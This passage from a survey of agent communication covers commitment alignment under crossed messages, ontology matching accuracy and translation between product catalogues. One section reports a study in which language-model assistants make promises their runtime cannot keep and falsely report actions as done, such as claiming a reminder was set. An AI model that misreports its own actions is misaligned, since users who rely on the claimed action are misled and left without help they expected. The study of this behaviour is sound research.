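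Some checks are easier because they ignore belief. JADE, a software platform for FIPA agents, originally ignored the formal meanings of messages. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes an extension that, for example, stops an agent from sending an "inform" whose content is an action instead of a statement. This check catches malformed messages but doesn't detect insincere ones.

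Wooldridge's approach could work for a company that checks its own agents, or for a marketplace that inspects programs before it admits them, but not for two competing firms that keep their programs secret. Even a perfect inspection would only establish what the seller believed and intended when it sent the message. That may help a buyer decide whether to rely on a promise, but it doesn't establish what the seller owes if the parcel is late.

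Public commitments avoid this inspection, but the agents still need to agree on which messages create them. In his lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) observes that the broad meanings in a standard rarely fit a particular application, so developers add undocumented meanings of their own. He recommends dropping the fixed set of message types and letting each application define its own in terms of commitments. Two developers then have to define "quote" in compatible ways, and if they don't, an agent may not find out until it has paid.

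### What it means for commitments to align

Each agent works out which commitments are in force from the messages it has sent and received. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call agents aligned if, whenever an agent infers a commitment in which it is the creditor, the debtor infers that commitment too. If S(x) is everything that the debtor x can infer from its messages and S(y) is the same for the creditor y, this means

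C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(y) ⇒ C(x, y, r, u) ∈ S(x)

Alignment only requires the debtor to recognize the commitments its creditor expects. If a merchant thinks it owes a customer a receipt and the customer doesn't expect one, the two are still aligned, because the customer has no expectation that could be disappointed. Chopra and Singh call such extra commitments harmless, but they can still burden the debtor, for instance if a seller holds back stock for a buyer who doesn't know about the offer.

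Chopra and Singh identify two causes of misalignment. Agents may give incompatible meanings to the messages they exchange, as with the quote. Or they may agree on what each message means but observe different messages, or the same messages in a different order.

### Comparing the meanings of messages

The 2008 paper deals with incompatible meanings. It uses a distinction that goes back to Kant, between rules about what an action counts as and rules about when someone may perform it. At an auction, one rule makes a raised hand count as a bid, while another forbids bids after the auctioneer has declared a winner. Chopra and Singh call the "counts as" rules constitutive, and they describe each agent by a list of them:

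- Offer means C(merchant, customer, pay, goods)
- PayCash means pay
- GoodsShip means goods

The customer has one list and the merchant has another. Before the agents exchange any messages, a program compares the two. It takes every rule that would give one agent a claim against the other and checks that:

- the debtor's list attaches a commitment to the same message that asks for no more, and promises no less, than the creditor expects;
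- the debtor recognises every way in which the creditor expects to meet the condition;
- the creditor recognises every way in which the debtor expects to deliver the result.

These are some of the paper's examples:

| Customer's understanding | Merchant's understanding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An offer promises goods for payment | An offer promises goods and a receipt for payment | Aligned, because the merchant promises more than the customer expects |
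| An offer promises goods for payment | An offer promises only a receipt for payment | Misaligned as soon as the merchant makes an offer |
| Cash counts as payment | Only a credit card counts as payment | Misaligned once the customer pays cash |
| A card counts as payment, and a birth date proves age | A card counts as payment and also proves age | Aligned, because the customer sends more than the merchant needs |
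| A card counts as payment and also proves age | A card counts as payment, and a birth date proves age | Misaligned once the customer pays by card |

Chopra and Singh prove that two agents pass the check if and only if they will be aligned after any possible exchange, once all the messages have arrived. The program computes the answer from the rules alone, without simulating every sequence of messages.

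Agents can pass the check and still misunderstand each other. In one example, the merchant requires both payment and proof of age. The customer thinks that the card message proves its age and that the birth date is the payment, while the merchant thinks the opposite. Once the customer has sent both, the agents agree that the merchant owes the goods. In another example, the merchant has promised goods, but the customer would accept either goods or a refund. The customer takes the merchant's shipping message to be a refund, and both agents mark the commitment as discharged. Neither misunderstanding affects the commitment, but the second could cause trouble when the customer's agent updates its accounts.

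The method also assumes that the agents already share a vocabulary, so "goods" must mean the same thing in both lists. The two firms that classify webcams differently could both write "Offer means C(seller, buyer, pay, cameras)" and pass the check. Matching their vocabularies is a separate task. The 2008 method handles only two agents and has no rules for cancelling, releasing or delegating a commitment. Someone also has to obtain both lists, and each list is useful only if its agent follows it.

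### A rejection that crosses a repeated offer

The 2009 paper assumes that the agents give every message the same meaning, and shows that they can still become misaligned. Messages take time to arrive and agents can send them whenever they like, so messages can cross. In the running example, a bookseller called Bookie offers Alice a copy of *Beating the Odds* for 12 dollars:

C(Bookie, Alice, $12, Beating the Odds)

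A simple set of rules would be that an offer puts this commitment in force, and that it ends if Alice rejects the offer or Bookie cancels it. Chopra and Singh show how these rules fail:

1. Bookie sends the offer, and Alice receives it. Both infer the commitment.
2. Bookie gets no response and sends the offer again.
3. Before the second offer arrives, Alice sends a rejection.
4. Alice receives the second offer. The last message she has seen is an offer, so she infers that the commitment is in force.
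5. Bookie receives the rejection. The last message he has seen is a rejection, so he infers that the commitment has ended.

If Alice now pays 12 dollars, she will expect a book that Bookie does not think he owes her.

In another case, no messages cross. Bookie makes an offer, receives Alice's rejection, and then makes the offer again. Under the simple rules, both agents infer that the new offer is in force. But Alice has seen an offer, a rejection and an offer, in that order, just as she did when the messages crossed. Any rule that uses only what she has seen must therefore give her the same answer in both cases. Under Chopra and Singh's rules, she infers in both cases that there is no offer.

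Under their rule of **novel creation**, an offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has been in force before. A commitment is stronger if it asks for no more and promises no less. For example, two books for 12 dollars is stronger than one book for 12 dollars, which is stronger than one book for both 12 dollars and a coupon.

Under **complete erasure**, a rejection or cancellation ends the commitment it names and every weaker one. If a strictly stronger commitment is in force, the message has no effect.

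With these two rules, Bookie and Alice reach the same conclusion:

| | Order in which the agent sees the messages | Is the offer in force under the simple rules? | Is it in force under the new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookie | offer, offer, rejection | no | no |
| Alice | offer, rejection, offer | yes | no |

The rejection ends the commitment for both Bookie and Alice. The second offer changes nothing for Bookie, and for Alice it cannot restore the commitment afterward.

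The rule of **accommodation** covers a rejection that comes before its offer. Chopra and Singh compare this case, which is rare between two parties, to receiving a group reply to an email before the original. Suppose Alice rejects the book before Bookie's offer reaches her, but Bookie sees the offer before the rejection. Accommodation treats the rejected commitment as if it had already been in force, so by novel creation the late offer has no effect on Alice.

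Under these rules, if Alice rejects the book today, Bookie can't offer it again next month in the same words. He can put a new identifier in the terms, so that "$12 for order 1" and "$12 for order 2" are different conditions. He can also improve the offer. If he offers two books for $12, the stronger commitment takes effect and revives the commitment to sell *Beating the Odds* alone at that price. Alice can then end both commitments by rejecting the two-book offer, but rejecting only *Beating the Odds* would have no effect.

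### A cancellation that crosses a payment

Novel creation, complete erasure and accommodation do not resolve the case where Bookie offers the book and Alice sends him 12 dollars, but he cancels the offer before the money arrives.

Alice met the condition by paying, so she infers that Bookie now owes her the book unconditionally. The cancellation then arrives, but it applies only to the original conditional offer. Under complete erasure, it has no effect because the commitment she now infers is stronger. But Bookie cancelled the offer before he saw the payment, so he infers that Alice no longer had an offer to accept.

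Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either party's view. They add a rule of **priority**, under which the protocol (the shared rules for this kind of sale) specifies in advance which message wins:

| The protocol gives priority to | Who has to act | What that agent must send | What both then infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bookie, when the money arrives after he has cancelled | A new, unconditional commitment to supply the book | Bookie owes the book |
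| Cancellation | Alice, when the cancellation arrives after she has paid | A message releasing Bookie from the commitment | Bookie does not owe the book |

A similar choice arises in contract law when letters cross in the post. Priority determines only whether Bookie owes the book, so the protocol needs a separate commitment if Alice is to get a refund. Either choice also allows cheating. If payment has priority, Alice can read the cancellation, pay anyway and pretend that the messages crossed. If cancellation has priority, Bookie can wait for the money and then cancel. Chopra and Singh treat trust as a separate problem.

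The last rule, **notification**, covers events that only one agent observes. Suppose Alice promises to meet Bob at a lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees a clear sky and infers that Alice now has to come, but Alice is in a basement and doesn't know. Bob, the creditor, must tell her that the condition has come true. Likewise, a debtor who has delivered the result must tell the creditor.

### What the 2009 proof assumes

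Chopra and Singh prove that these rules keep any group of agents aligned. A creditor can gain a claim only if the debtor makes a commitment, which the debtor already knows about, or if the commitment's condition comes true, in which case the creditor has to notify the debtor. A debtor can stop inferring a commitment only because it has delivered the result, cancelled, or been released by the creditor. The creditor learns about a delivery or cancellation from the debtor's message, and it already knows about a release because it sent it.

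The proof holds only if no message is lost and messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent. The facts in a commitment must also be permanent, like "the book has been delivered", not temporary, like "the book is in stock". The definition applies only when the agents have sent all the required notices and no message is in transit. Otherwise, two agents could count as misaligned just because a payment was still on its way.

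Agents could instead wait for an acknowledgement before changing a commitment, so that both see every change in the same order. Chopra and Singh reject this because Bookie would then need Alice's approval to cancel his own offer.

### Separate transactions and third parties

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found a serious fault in their earlier rules. In their example, Alice, now the seller, offers Bob one book for 12 dollars and, in a separate transaction, another for 15 dollars. Bob pays for both while Alice's cancellation of the 15-dollar offer is on its way to him.

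After Bob pays, he infers two unconditional commitments, which the logic combines into one commitment to deliver both books. The combined commitment is stronger than the offer Alice cancelled, so her cancellation has no effect on Bob. Alice still infers that she owes only the 12-dollar book. If cancellation has priority, Bob has to restore alignment by releasing Alice from the combined commitment. But under complete erasure, this release also ends her commitment to deliver the 12-dollar book, which nobody wanted to cancel. If Bob had already paid Alice for a million other items, he would have to release her from those commitments too.

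The 2015 paper fixes this by giving every transaction an identifier, which appears in the terms of all its commitments, so the logic can no longer combine commitments from different transactions. A rejection or cancellation permanently ends the entire transaction, and a seller that changes its mind has to start a new one. Once an agent knows that an event in a transaction, such as a payment, has happened, it may not add further commitments to that transaction.

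The new rules also work when messages arrive out of order, which is useful in finance, where waiting to put messages in order may take too long, and on small devices that lack the memory to store them. The 2015 definition also applies to each commitment separately, so two agents can be aligned on one sale while messages about another are still in transit. This matters because a busy system may always have some messages in transit.

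Chopra and Singh also drop the priority rule. If Alice's cancellation crosses Bob's payment, the cancellation ends the transaction, and both agents infer that she does not owe him the book. Chopra and Singh present this as a simplification, but it always favors the agent that cancels. The two agents are perfectly aligned even though Bob has paid for a book and has no claim to it.

Sales often involve a third party. Under the 2009 rules, Bookie can ask Charlie to supply Alice's book, but this request doesn't commit Charlie to anything. Alice gains a claim against Charlie only when he makes her a promise. Bookie also remains committed to Alice unless he cancels.

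A third party may also know something that the debtor or creditor does not. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a merchant who promises that goods will ship within five time units of payment, provided that the customer pays within ten time units of the quote. A separate shipper sends the goods to the customer, so the merchant never sees the shipping message. If the message comes late, the customer infers that the merchant has broken the promise, but the merchant has no way to find out. Similarly, if the customer pays an escrow service that holds the money for the merchant, the customer expects the merchant to ship, but the merchant doesn't know about the payment.

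Tosca is a method for finding and filling such gaps automatically. It starts from a description of the messages that agents can send and what they must know before sending them, and a description of the commitments that those messages create. From these, it works out what each party needs to learn. If a creditor can infer that a commitment has come into force, that its condition has come true or that the debtor has violated it, the debtor must be able to learn this too. If a debtor can infer that it has discharged a commitment or that the commitment has expired, the creditor must be able to learn this too. In the escrow example, Tosca adds a message in which the customer tells the merchant about the payment.

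The method can also handle a promise that depends on another promise. The escrow service promises to pass the money to the merchant once the merchant has kept its promise to the customer. The escrow service therefore needs to know about the quote and the shipment, so Tosca adds messages that tell it about both.

King and colleagues prove that the added messages always make alignment possible, though not guaranteed, because an agent may choose not to send them. Deadlines also depend on clocks, so the proof assumes that the two agents learn of events in time to draw the same conclusions. According to King and colleagues, this assumption holds if time limits are about ten times longer than any message delay or difference between clocks. Longer time limits do not help the London seller and the Paris buyer, whose clocks are accurate but who disagree about when Friday ends.

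These four papers rely on proofs and worked examples. They show that crossed messages can cause misalignment and how to prevent it, but not how often it happens between real trading agents.

### Promises that an assistant cannot keep

Two parties can agree that a promise exists even though the debtor has no means of keeping it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) studies such promises when language-model assistants make them to human users, but does not test promises between agents.

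A chatbot that replies "I will remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user writes to it. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the assistant's tools or runtime (the software that runs it) can carry it out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the operator has configured the assistant, while FIPA's conditions are hard to check because they depend on what a language model believes and intends.

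A promise can be empty because the assistant lacks the right tool, will not be running at the right time, or has promised something on behalf of someone else. "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the assistant cannot pass the request to a colleague. The study also counts false reports as failures, for example "Reminder set" when the assistant has not set a reminder. It also counts a promise as a failure if the assistant could keep it by calling a tool, such as a scheduler, but never does so.

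The researchers used 293 requests for help that would outlast the conversation. Users asked for a reminder to pay the rent, for instance, or asked the assistant to remember a shellfish allergy. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered these requests with five different sets of tools. The models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the instructions contained no explanation of the runtime, the models failed at these rates:

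| Tools available | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools plus a scheduler and reminders | 14.8% |
| Basic tools plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools plus a way to pass requests to a human team | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% falsely reported an action as done. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for the best of the four models to 59.7% for the worst. A frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses under the same conditions. In most of its other responses, it openly declined the request or explained how users could arrange it themselves.

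Tang and colleagues then added a short description of the runtime to the instructions. For an assistant without tools, it stated that the model runs only when the user sends a message, cannot act in between, does not remember past conversations and cannot contact anyone. The failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0% for the open-weight models and from 4.4% to 1.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But when the open-weight models had a scheduler, a similar description did not change their failure rate. That description stated what the models could do but did not tell them to use the scheduler.

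Explicitly instructing the models to call the right tool or decline the request cut failures by 40.6 percentage points when they had no tools, but by only 4.4 points when they had a scheduler. With the scheduler, the instructions also made the models refuse 8.8 points more of the requests they could have carried out. Checking each reply and rewriting those that failed made the replies more honest, but did not set any reminders. It cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and by 12.5 points with a scheduler, where refusals rose by only 0.8 points.

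The exact failure rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own. On a sample that people had also labelled, it found 92% of the failures, but people had labelled only 69% of the replies it marked as failures the same way. After allowing for these false alarms, Tang and colleagues put the rate for open-weight models without tools at at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests. About half came from templates that the researchers wrote, and the models failed on 51.7% of these, compared with 26.2% of the requests taken from voice-assistant commands.

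A buyer's agent may be more vulnerable to empty promises than a person is. If a seller's agent writes "I'll confirm the order tomorrow", the buyer's agent might plan its other purchases around that confirmation without asking how it will be sent. The seller's firm could check whether its agent can send one, but the buyer's agent could not, because the check requires access to the seller's configuration.

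## Translating between two agents' vocabularies

Chopra and Singh's check on message meanings works only if "goods" means the same in both agents' lists. Firms that keep their own catalogues therefore need a program to translate between them, and an error in the translation can become an error in the contract. Two catalogues can differ in at least five ways that affect a deal:

| Difference | Example from the camera trade |
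|---|---|
| Names | One firm's "lens cap" is the other's "lens cover", or both firms sell a "kit" but only one includes a lens |
| Units | One price list is in euros and the other in dollars |
| Granularity | The seller lists new and refurbished cameras separately, and the buyer has one heading for both |
| Scope | The seller offers extended warranties, and the buyer's catalogue has no heading for services |
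| Identity of items | The seller gives the black and silver versions of a camera two stock numbers, and the buyer treats them as one product |

Bailin and Truszkowski's *Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* describes two companies that merge and find that their teams use different terms for the same thing (synonyms) and the same term for different things (homonyms). An agent can reply "not-understood" to an unfamiliar synonym, but a homonym such as "kit" does not trigger that reply.

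One agent's vocabulary may leave out a unit that another's includes. McNeill (2006), in *Dynamic Ontology Refinement*, gives the example of an American ontology that describes money by an amount and an owner, because its designers assumed amounts would be in dollars. A European version adds a third entry for the currency. If the American agent sends a price of 90, the European agent has to guess the currency or ask.

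The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which compares matching programs every year, has one test that scores the matching of individual items separately. The test assumes that each database represents a thing only once (OAEI, 2025). If a seller has two stock numbers for one camera model, this assumption fails, and a buyer who orders one of every model could receive the same model twice.

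### Why the relation between two concepts matters

A correspondence is a claim about how a concept in one ontology relates to a concept in another. Laera, Blacoe and colleagues, in *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS*, write it as two entities, a relation and a degree of confidence, for example:

⟨buyer's "Digital Cameras", seller's "Photo and Cameras", narrower than, 0.9⟩

An ontology alignment is a set of correspondences between two ontologies. The confidence of a correspondence is the matching program's own score, and a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten correspondences with that score are right.

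*Ontology negotiation in heterogeneous multi-agent systems* (Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues, 2007) compares concepts by the sets of things that ontology developers intended them to cover. Two concepts can be the same, one can be narrower than the other, or they can partly overlap or be disjoint.

Suppose the seller's category "Photo and Cameras" also covers tripods and photo paper. The buyer's category "Digital Cameras" is narrower, but a matching program records the two as the same. The buyer's order for twenty digital cameras then reaches the seller as an order for twenty items from "Photo and Cameras". The seller accepts, picks the cheapest twenty and ships photo paper. The translation created this false agreement. Without a translation, the seller's agent could have replied that it did not understand "Digital Cameras".

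The same error does less harm in the other direction. If the buyer has the broad heading and the seller has the narrow one, the buyer orders twenty items from "Photo and Cameras" and receives twenty digital cameras, which all fit its heading. The buyer might have preferred some tripods, but it can't claim a breach. A translated order is safe for the buyer when R(seller) lies inside R(buyer). Recording "same as" implies that orders are safe in both directions.

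### How matching programs find correspondences

Laera and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that two concepts correspond, based on the concepts' names, their properties, their neighbours in the ontology, the items they cover and their logical definitions.

A program that compares names can count synonyms and spelling variants as matches, often using a dictionary database such as WordNet. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that WordNet had no entry for "NBA", the American basketball league and one of Yahoo's news headings. They add that the "International" news of Reuters, which they describe as an American company, includes everything under the BBC's "UK" heading. The BBC's agent would not find this in WordNet.

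A program can also use the vocabularies' structure as evidence. Two headings are more likely to correspond if their entries have the same properties, such as price and sensor size, with the same kinds of value, or if the headings above and below them correspond. Relying on nearby matches can spread mistakes, because one wrong match counts in favour of others.

If both firms identify products by barcode, a program can also compare the products in each category. It might find that the seller's "Photo and Cameras" contains all of the buyer's digital cameras, along with many products that the buyer lists elsewhere. This would be direct evidence that the buyer's category is "narrower than" the seller's, which the category names alone would not provide.

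Logical reasoning is most useful for rejecting correspondences. Suppose the seller's ontology has a rule that nothing is both a camera and a computer accessory, and a proposed ontology alignment puts webcams under both. Together they imply that webcams cannot exist, so at least one correspondence or rule must be wrong. But this works only if the rule is written down. Laera and colleagues give logical evidence less weight in a lightweight ontology, and most product catalogues are lightweight.

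Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to match concepts. *Automated Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation for Cognitive Network Management Systems* (Janz, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that ask a model directly whether two concepts correspond, use a model as one part of a conventional matcher, or have a model define each concept and then compare the definitions. The Agent-OM system divides the matching between two cooperating agents built on language models.

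### How accurate the matching programs are

Precision is the share of a program's proposed correspondences that are right, and recall is the share of the right correspondences that it finds. For trading agents, a wrong correspondence can cause a false agreement, and a missed one can cause a missed agreement.

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation with 12 tracks and 20 participants. In one of the oldest tracks, programs match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. A program called Matcha came first. About 49 of every 1,000 correspondences it proposed were wrong (a precision of 0.951), and it missed about 69 of every 1,000 correct ones (a recall of 0.931).

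A trading firm should not expect the same accuracy on a new supplier's catalogue. OAEI has used the anatomy data since 2007, the right answers are public, and the rules allow participants to tune their programs on such tracks. Many of the matches are also easy because the two classes have the same name, so OAEI reports a separate figure, recall+, for matches between classes with different names.

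Results vary much more across languages. In a track that matches archaeology vocabularies in several languages, precision ranged from 0.17 to 1.0. On another multilingual track, OAEI concludes that programs still have trouble balancing accuracy with the ability to handle many language pairs. OAEI also found that two programs in its conference track, LSMatch and MDMapper, do not match properties at all, so in a contract they would leave out the price and the delivery date.

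The scores also give little information about the error that sent photo paper to the camera buyer. In nine of the 12 tracks, "same as" is the only relation listed. In the anatomy track, the organisers remove all other relations from a program's answers before scoring, so a program gets no credit for correctly reporting "narrower than".

One track does test more complex correspondences, in which a concept in one ontology matches a formula in the other. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology matches "paper with a decision that is an acceptance" in another. A trading agent would need the same kind of formula to translate "refurbished camera" for a firm that records an item's condition separately. OAEI lists scores of 0.529 and 0.554 for two tasks in this track. The track has its own scoring methods, so these scores can't be compared directly with the anatomy results.

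People can disagree about which correspondences are right. For one version of the conference track, the organisers asked a group of people about each correspondence and scored it by the share who agreed with it. One evaluation method counts a correspondence as right if at least half of the group accepted it. If the staff of two firms disagreed about a correspondence in this way, no matching program could settle the mismatch for them.

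Outsiders have checked the language-model matchers less thoroughly. Agent-OM's developers claim it does about as well as the best other systems on simple tasks and better on complex ones. But in OAEI's circular economy track, the organisers scored correspondences that the developers had produced with a commercial language model, rather than running Agent-OM themselves. The anatomy track's organisers ran the programs on their own machine, with exceptions for Agent-OM and LogMapLLM. OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) accepts some results on trust but labels them separately.

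### What 95% accuracy means for a contract with ten terms

A contract can fail because of a single bad term. Suppose a contract has ten terms and a program translates each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four contracts in ten contain at least one error. For all ten terms to be right in 95% of contracts, the program would have to translate each term correctly about 99.5% of the time.

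This calculation assumes that an error in one term makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the chance of a fully correct contract can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, even though the program still gets each term right 95% of the time on average:

| How the errors occur | Contracts with all ten terms right |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same contract | 50% |
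| Independently | 60% |
| Mostly in one pair of firms out of ten | 81% |
| Always in all ten terms at once | 95% |

In every row, the average contract has half an error. Half of all contracts have exactly one error if errors never occur together, while 5% have ten if they always do. The third row assumes that nine pairs of firms in ten have similar catalogues, so the program gets 99% of their terms right, and that it gets 59% right for the remaining pair.

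Translation errors probably occur together. A matcher that relies on neighbouring concepts can turn one mistake into several, and a program that confuses two currencies will get every price wrong. The wide range of precision in the archaeology track also suggests that some pairs of vocabularies are much harder to match than others, although differences between the programs could explain part of it. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates the share of contracts with an error and understates how many errors those contracts have.

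The average matters less to a buyer than whether its own supplier is one of the difficult ones. In the third row, firms with similar catalogues get 90% of their contracts fully correct, but the difficult pair gets only about 0.5% fully correct.

Precision covers only the correspondences that a program proposes, not the ones it misses. If every term in a contract has exactly one counterpart, the chance of finding it is closer to the program's recall than to its precision. Matcha's recall on the anatomy benchmark is 0.931, so if errors are independent, it would match every term in a ten-term contract correctly about 49% of the time. Only some of the errors would lead to a dispute.

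### Learning a concept from definitions and examples

Matching two whole ontologies in advance is difficult when agents can join a market at any time and catalogues keep changing. In the news trade, for example, Yahoo once had a temporary heading for the Asian tsunami. Van Diggelen and colleagues designed a protocol called ANEMONE that lets two agents translate only the concepts they need, when they need them:

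1. The speaker chooses a concept for its message. This can be one that both agents know they share, or a more specific one that the hearer might not know. The speaker also marks whether the concept is exactly what it means or only a more general one.
2. The hearer looks for the most specific concept of its own that covers the one in the message. It then replies "OK", asks for something more specific, or reports that it does not understand.
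3. If the hearer does not understand, the speaker defines the concept by its relations to concepts that they already share.
4. If the hearer still cannot relate the new concept to all of its own, the speaker sends examples of things that belong to the concept and things that do not.
5. The hearer sorts the examples with its own concepts and records the relations. The speaker then sends the original message again.

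Neither agent has to reveal its whole ontology, but a seller might have to send the buyer a sample of its products. ANEMONE also has every agent put a unique prefix on the names of its concepts, so two agents never assume that a word they share means the same thing to both.

The hearer calculates two rates for each of its own concepts, using the speaker's examples. The true positive rate is the share of positive examples that the hearer's concept covers, and the true negative rate is the share of negative examples that it excludes. Assuming perfect sorting and every possible example, the two concepts are the same if both rates are 100% and disjoint if the true positive rate is 0%. The hearer's concept is narrower if only the true negative rate is 100%, and broader if only the true positive rate is 100%. Otherwise, the concepts overlap.

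Van Diggelen and colleagues tested ANEMONE on agents for four news providers: the BBC, Reuters, Yahoo and Moreover. Each agent had a few headings and about 200 articles for each, which it used to learn to recognise the topic. Because sorting is never perfect in practice, the agents treated any rate of at least 75% as if it were 100%, and a true positive rate of 40% or less as if it were 0%. These are some of their results:

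| Speaker's heading | Hearer's heading | True positive rate | True negative rate | Relation recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science News (Yahoo) | Science (Reuters) | 76% | 100% | Same |
| Sports (Reuters) | Sports News (Yahoo) | 90% | 81% | Same |
| NBA (Yahoo) | Basketball (Moreover) | 100% | 51% | NBA is narrower |
| Sports (Yahoo) | Tennis (Moreover) | 27% | 78% | Disjoint |

The relation between the two science headings depended on the threshold. Reuters's agent recognised 76% of Yahoo's science articles as science, just above the 75% threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it would have recorded its own heading as narrower than Yahoo's. Stricter thresholds are not always better, because they make agents record more concepts as merely overlapping, which tells them little about any particular item.

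The result for tennis looks wrong, as does a similar result for boxing. Both came from the same set of examples, so they also show how translation errors can occur together. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that Yahoo's sports heading might not have covered tennis, in which case the result would be right. The agents could not tell whether it did, because the examples were their only evidence of what the heading meant.

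Mistakes could also spread to other agents, because an agent could reuse a heading it had learned. Reuters's agent learned "Science News" from Yahoo's and then used it in a message to Moreover's agent, which had learned the same heading separately. Van Diggelen and colleagues accepted some errors because a misplaced news article does little harm, but write that the method would need improvement where correctness is critical. The test covered nine conversations, too few to estimate an error rate for trade.

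Bailin and Truszkowski designed an earlier protocol for scientific archives, in which an agent can say how it interprets a message and ask the sender to confirm or clarify. This would help catch homonyms, provided the agent uses it. But van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues (2006) point out in *ANEMONE* that the protocol records only equivalent concepts, so it cannot record that "NBA" is narrower than "Basketball".

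### Approximate translation in statements and orders

Often the other agent has no exact counterpart for a concept, so a translation can only be approximate. Van Diggelen and colleagues require it to be sound, which means that whatever the speaker's concept covers, the hearer's concept must cover too. If c is the concept that the speaker means and e is the one that the hearer ends up with,

I(c) ⊆ I(e)

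Every NBA article is a basketball article, so translating "NBA" as "Basketball" produces a true statement. The translation must also be lossless, meaning that the hearer has no more specific concept that still covers everything the speaker meant.

A translation that the protocol counts as lossless can still drop much of the original meaning. Moreover's agent had headings for basketball, tennis and boxing but not for science, so it filed Yahoo's science news under "Article", its most general concept, and replied "OK". If a buyer asks for a new camera and the seller's ontology has no concept for an item's condition, "new camera" becomes "camera". The seller's agent has no better translation, so the agents have nothing further to negotiate under the protocol.

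Soundness protects the hearer of a statement, but it does not protect the buyer in an order. "This parcel contains a digital camera" remains true if it becomes "this parcel contains something from Photo and Cameras". An order for a digital camera should not become an order for anything under that heading, because the seller could then satisfy it with a tripod. A buyer's order needs the opposite condition:

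I(e) ⊆ I(c)

The seller's concept must be the same as the buyer's or narrower. If the seller has no such concept, the buyer's agent has to add a condition or withhold the order.

A seller's offer works like a statement. If the seller offers "Digital Cameras" and the buyer translates this as "Photo and Cameras", whatever the seller delivers will fit the buyer's translation. A buyer's agent could therefore reduce the risk by ordering in the seller's terms instead of translating its request, though it would still have to find out what those terms cover.

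Someone has to do the translation, and both agents may want to avoid it. Van Diggelen, Beun and colleagues observe in *Ontology Negotiation* that an agent saves effort if it can make the others adapt to its ontology. A large marketplace may be able to insist on this, but a small supplier usually has to learn each customer's vocabulary.

### Arguing over correspondences

Different matching programs can propose different correspondences for the same two catalogues, and the agents then have to choose between them. Laera and colleagues describe a method in which they do so by exchanging arguments:

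1. The buyer's agent asks for the seller's ontology. In return, it sends only those of its own terms that its request involves.
2. Both agents fetch candidate correspondences from a shared repository, along with the evidence for each.
3. Each agent argues for a candidate if its confidence is high enough and the evidence includes the kind that the agent trusts most. Otherwise, it argues against the candidate.
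4. The agents exchange their arguments, and each works out which arguments it accepts.
5. They compare the results and adopt the correspondences that are acceptable to both.
6. The buyer's agent sends its request, and the two agents use the adopted correspondences to check whether any of the seller's services match it.

Each agent has a private minimum confidence and a private ranking of the five kinds of evidence. The ranking determines which arguments the agent accepts. Arguments for and against a correspondence attack each other, but an attack fails if the agent ranks the evidence behind the attacked argument above the evidence behind the attacking one.

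Suppose the repository contains the false claim that "Digital Cameras" is the same as "Photo and Cameras". The similar names support the claim, but some of the seller's subheadings, such as tripods, have no counterpart on the buyer's side. If the buyer's agent gives priority to names and the seller's agent to structure, the buyer's agent accepts the correspondence and the seller's agent rejects it. Because they disagree, the agents do not adopt it, and the buyer does not end up with photo paper.

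But if both agents trust names more than structure, they will adopt the false correspondence. Their agreement shows that they weigh the evidence in similar ways, but they may both be wrong. Laera and colleagues suggest that each agent choose its ranking to suit its own ontology, for example by relying on names if the ontology has little structure. Two firms with simple catalogues would then both rely on names, and neither would object to a misleading name.

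The method also requires the seller to hand over its ontology, which some firms would not accept. The shared repository creates another privacy problem, because useful correspondences from a firm's earlier deals may reveal what it buys or from whom. The firm could disclose only those that the current contract needs, but the other firm would then have no way to know whether it had seen the best candidate correspondence.

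### Repair after a failed exchange

McNeill assumes that an agent cannot inspect another agent's ontology, partly because the ontology may be commercially sensitive. In her Ontology Refinement System (ORS), an agent makes a plan based on its own ontology, without first matching it to others, and carries out the plan by exchanging messages with other agents. If a step fails, the agent looks for the cause, asks a few more questions, changes its ontology and makes a new plan. It repeats this until it reaches its goal or can no longer find a plan.

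In McNeill's money example, a buyer's agent might plan a payment that specifies only an amount and an owner. The payment would fail because the seller's agent also requires a currency, so the buyer's agent would add a currency field to its description of money and try again. The seller's agent reveals very little, since it only has to say whether particular statements are true, fill in missing values and say what class an object belongs to.

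ORS works for ontologies that are already similar, such as two versions of the same original. It cannot diagnose arbitrary changes, such as concepts renamed at random. McNeill also assumes that the agents are honest and helpful, and that the agent with the failed plan believes what the others tell it. ORS does not assess which ontology is more likely to be right. A buyer's agent that followed this approach might learn from one seller that webcams are cameras and then accept webcams from everyone else.

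For trade, the main limitation of repair is that it starts only after something has visibly failed. A missing currency can stop a payment immediately, but a false agreement produces no error as the seller accepts the order, the buyer pays and the parcel ships. By the time the buyer's agent has something to diagnose, the money and the goods have changed hands. Repair could prevent the same mistake in the next order, but it would not settle who bears the cost of the first one.

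### A 2026 proposal for agents built on language models

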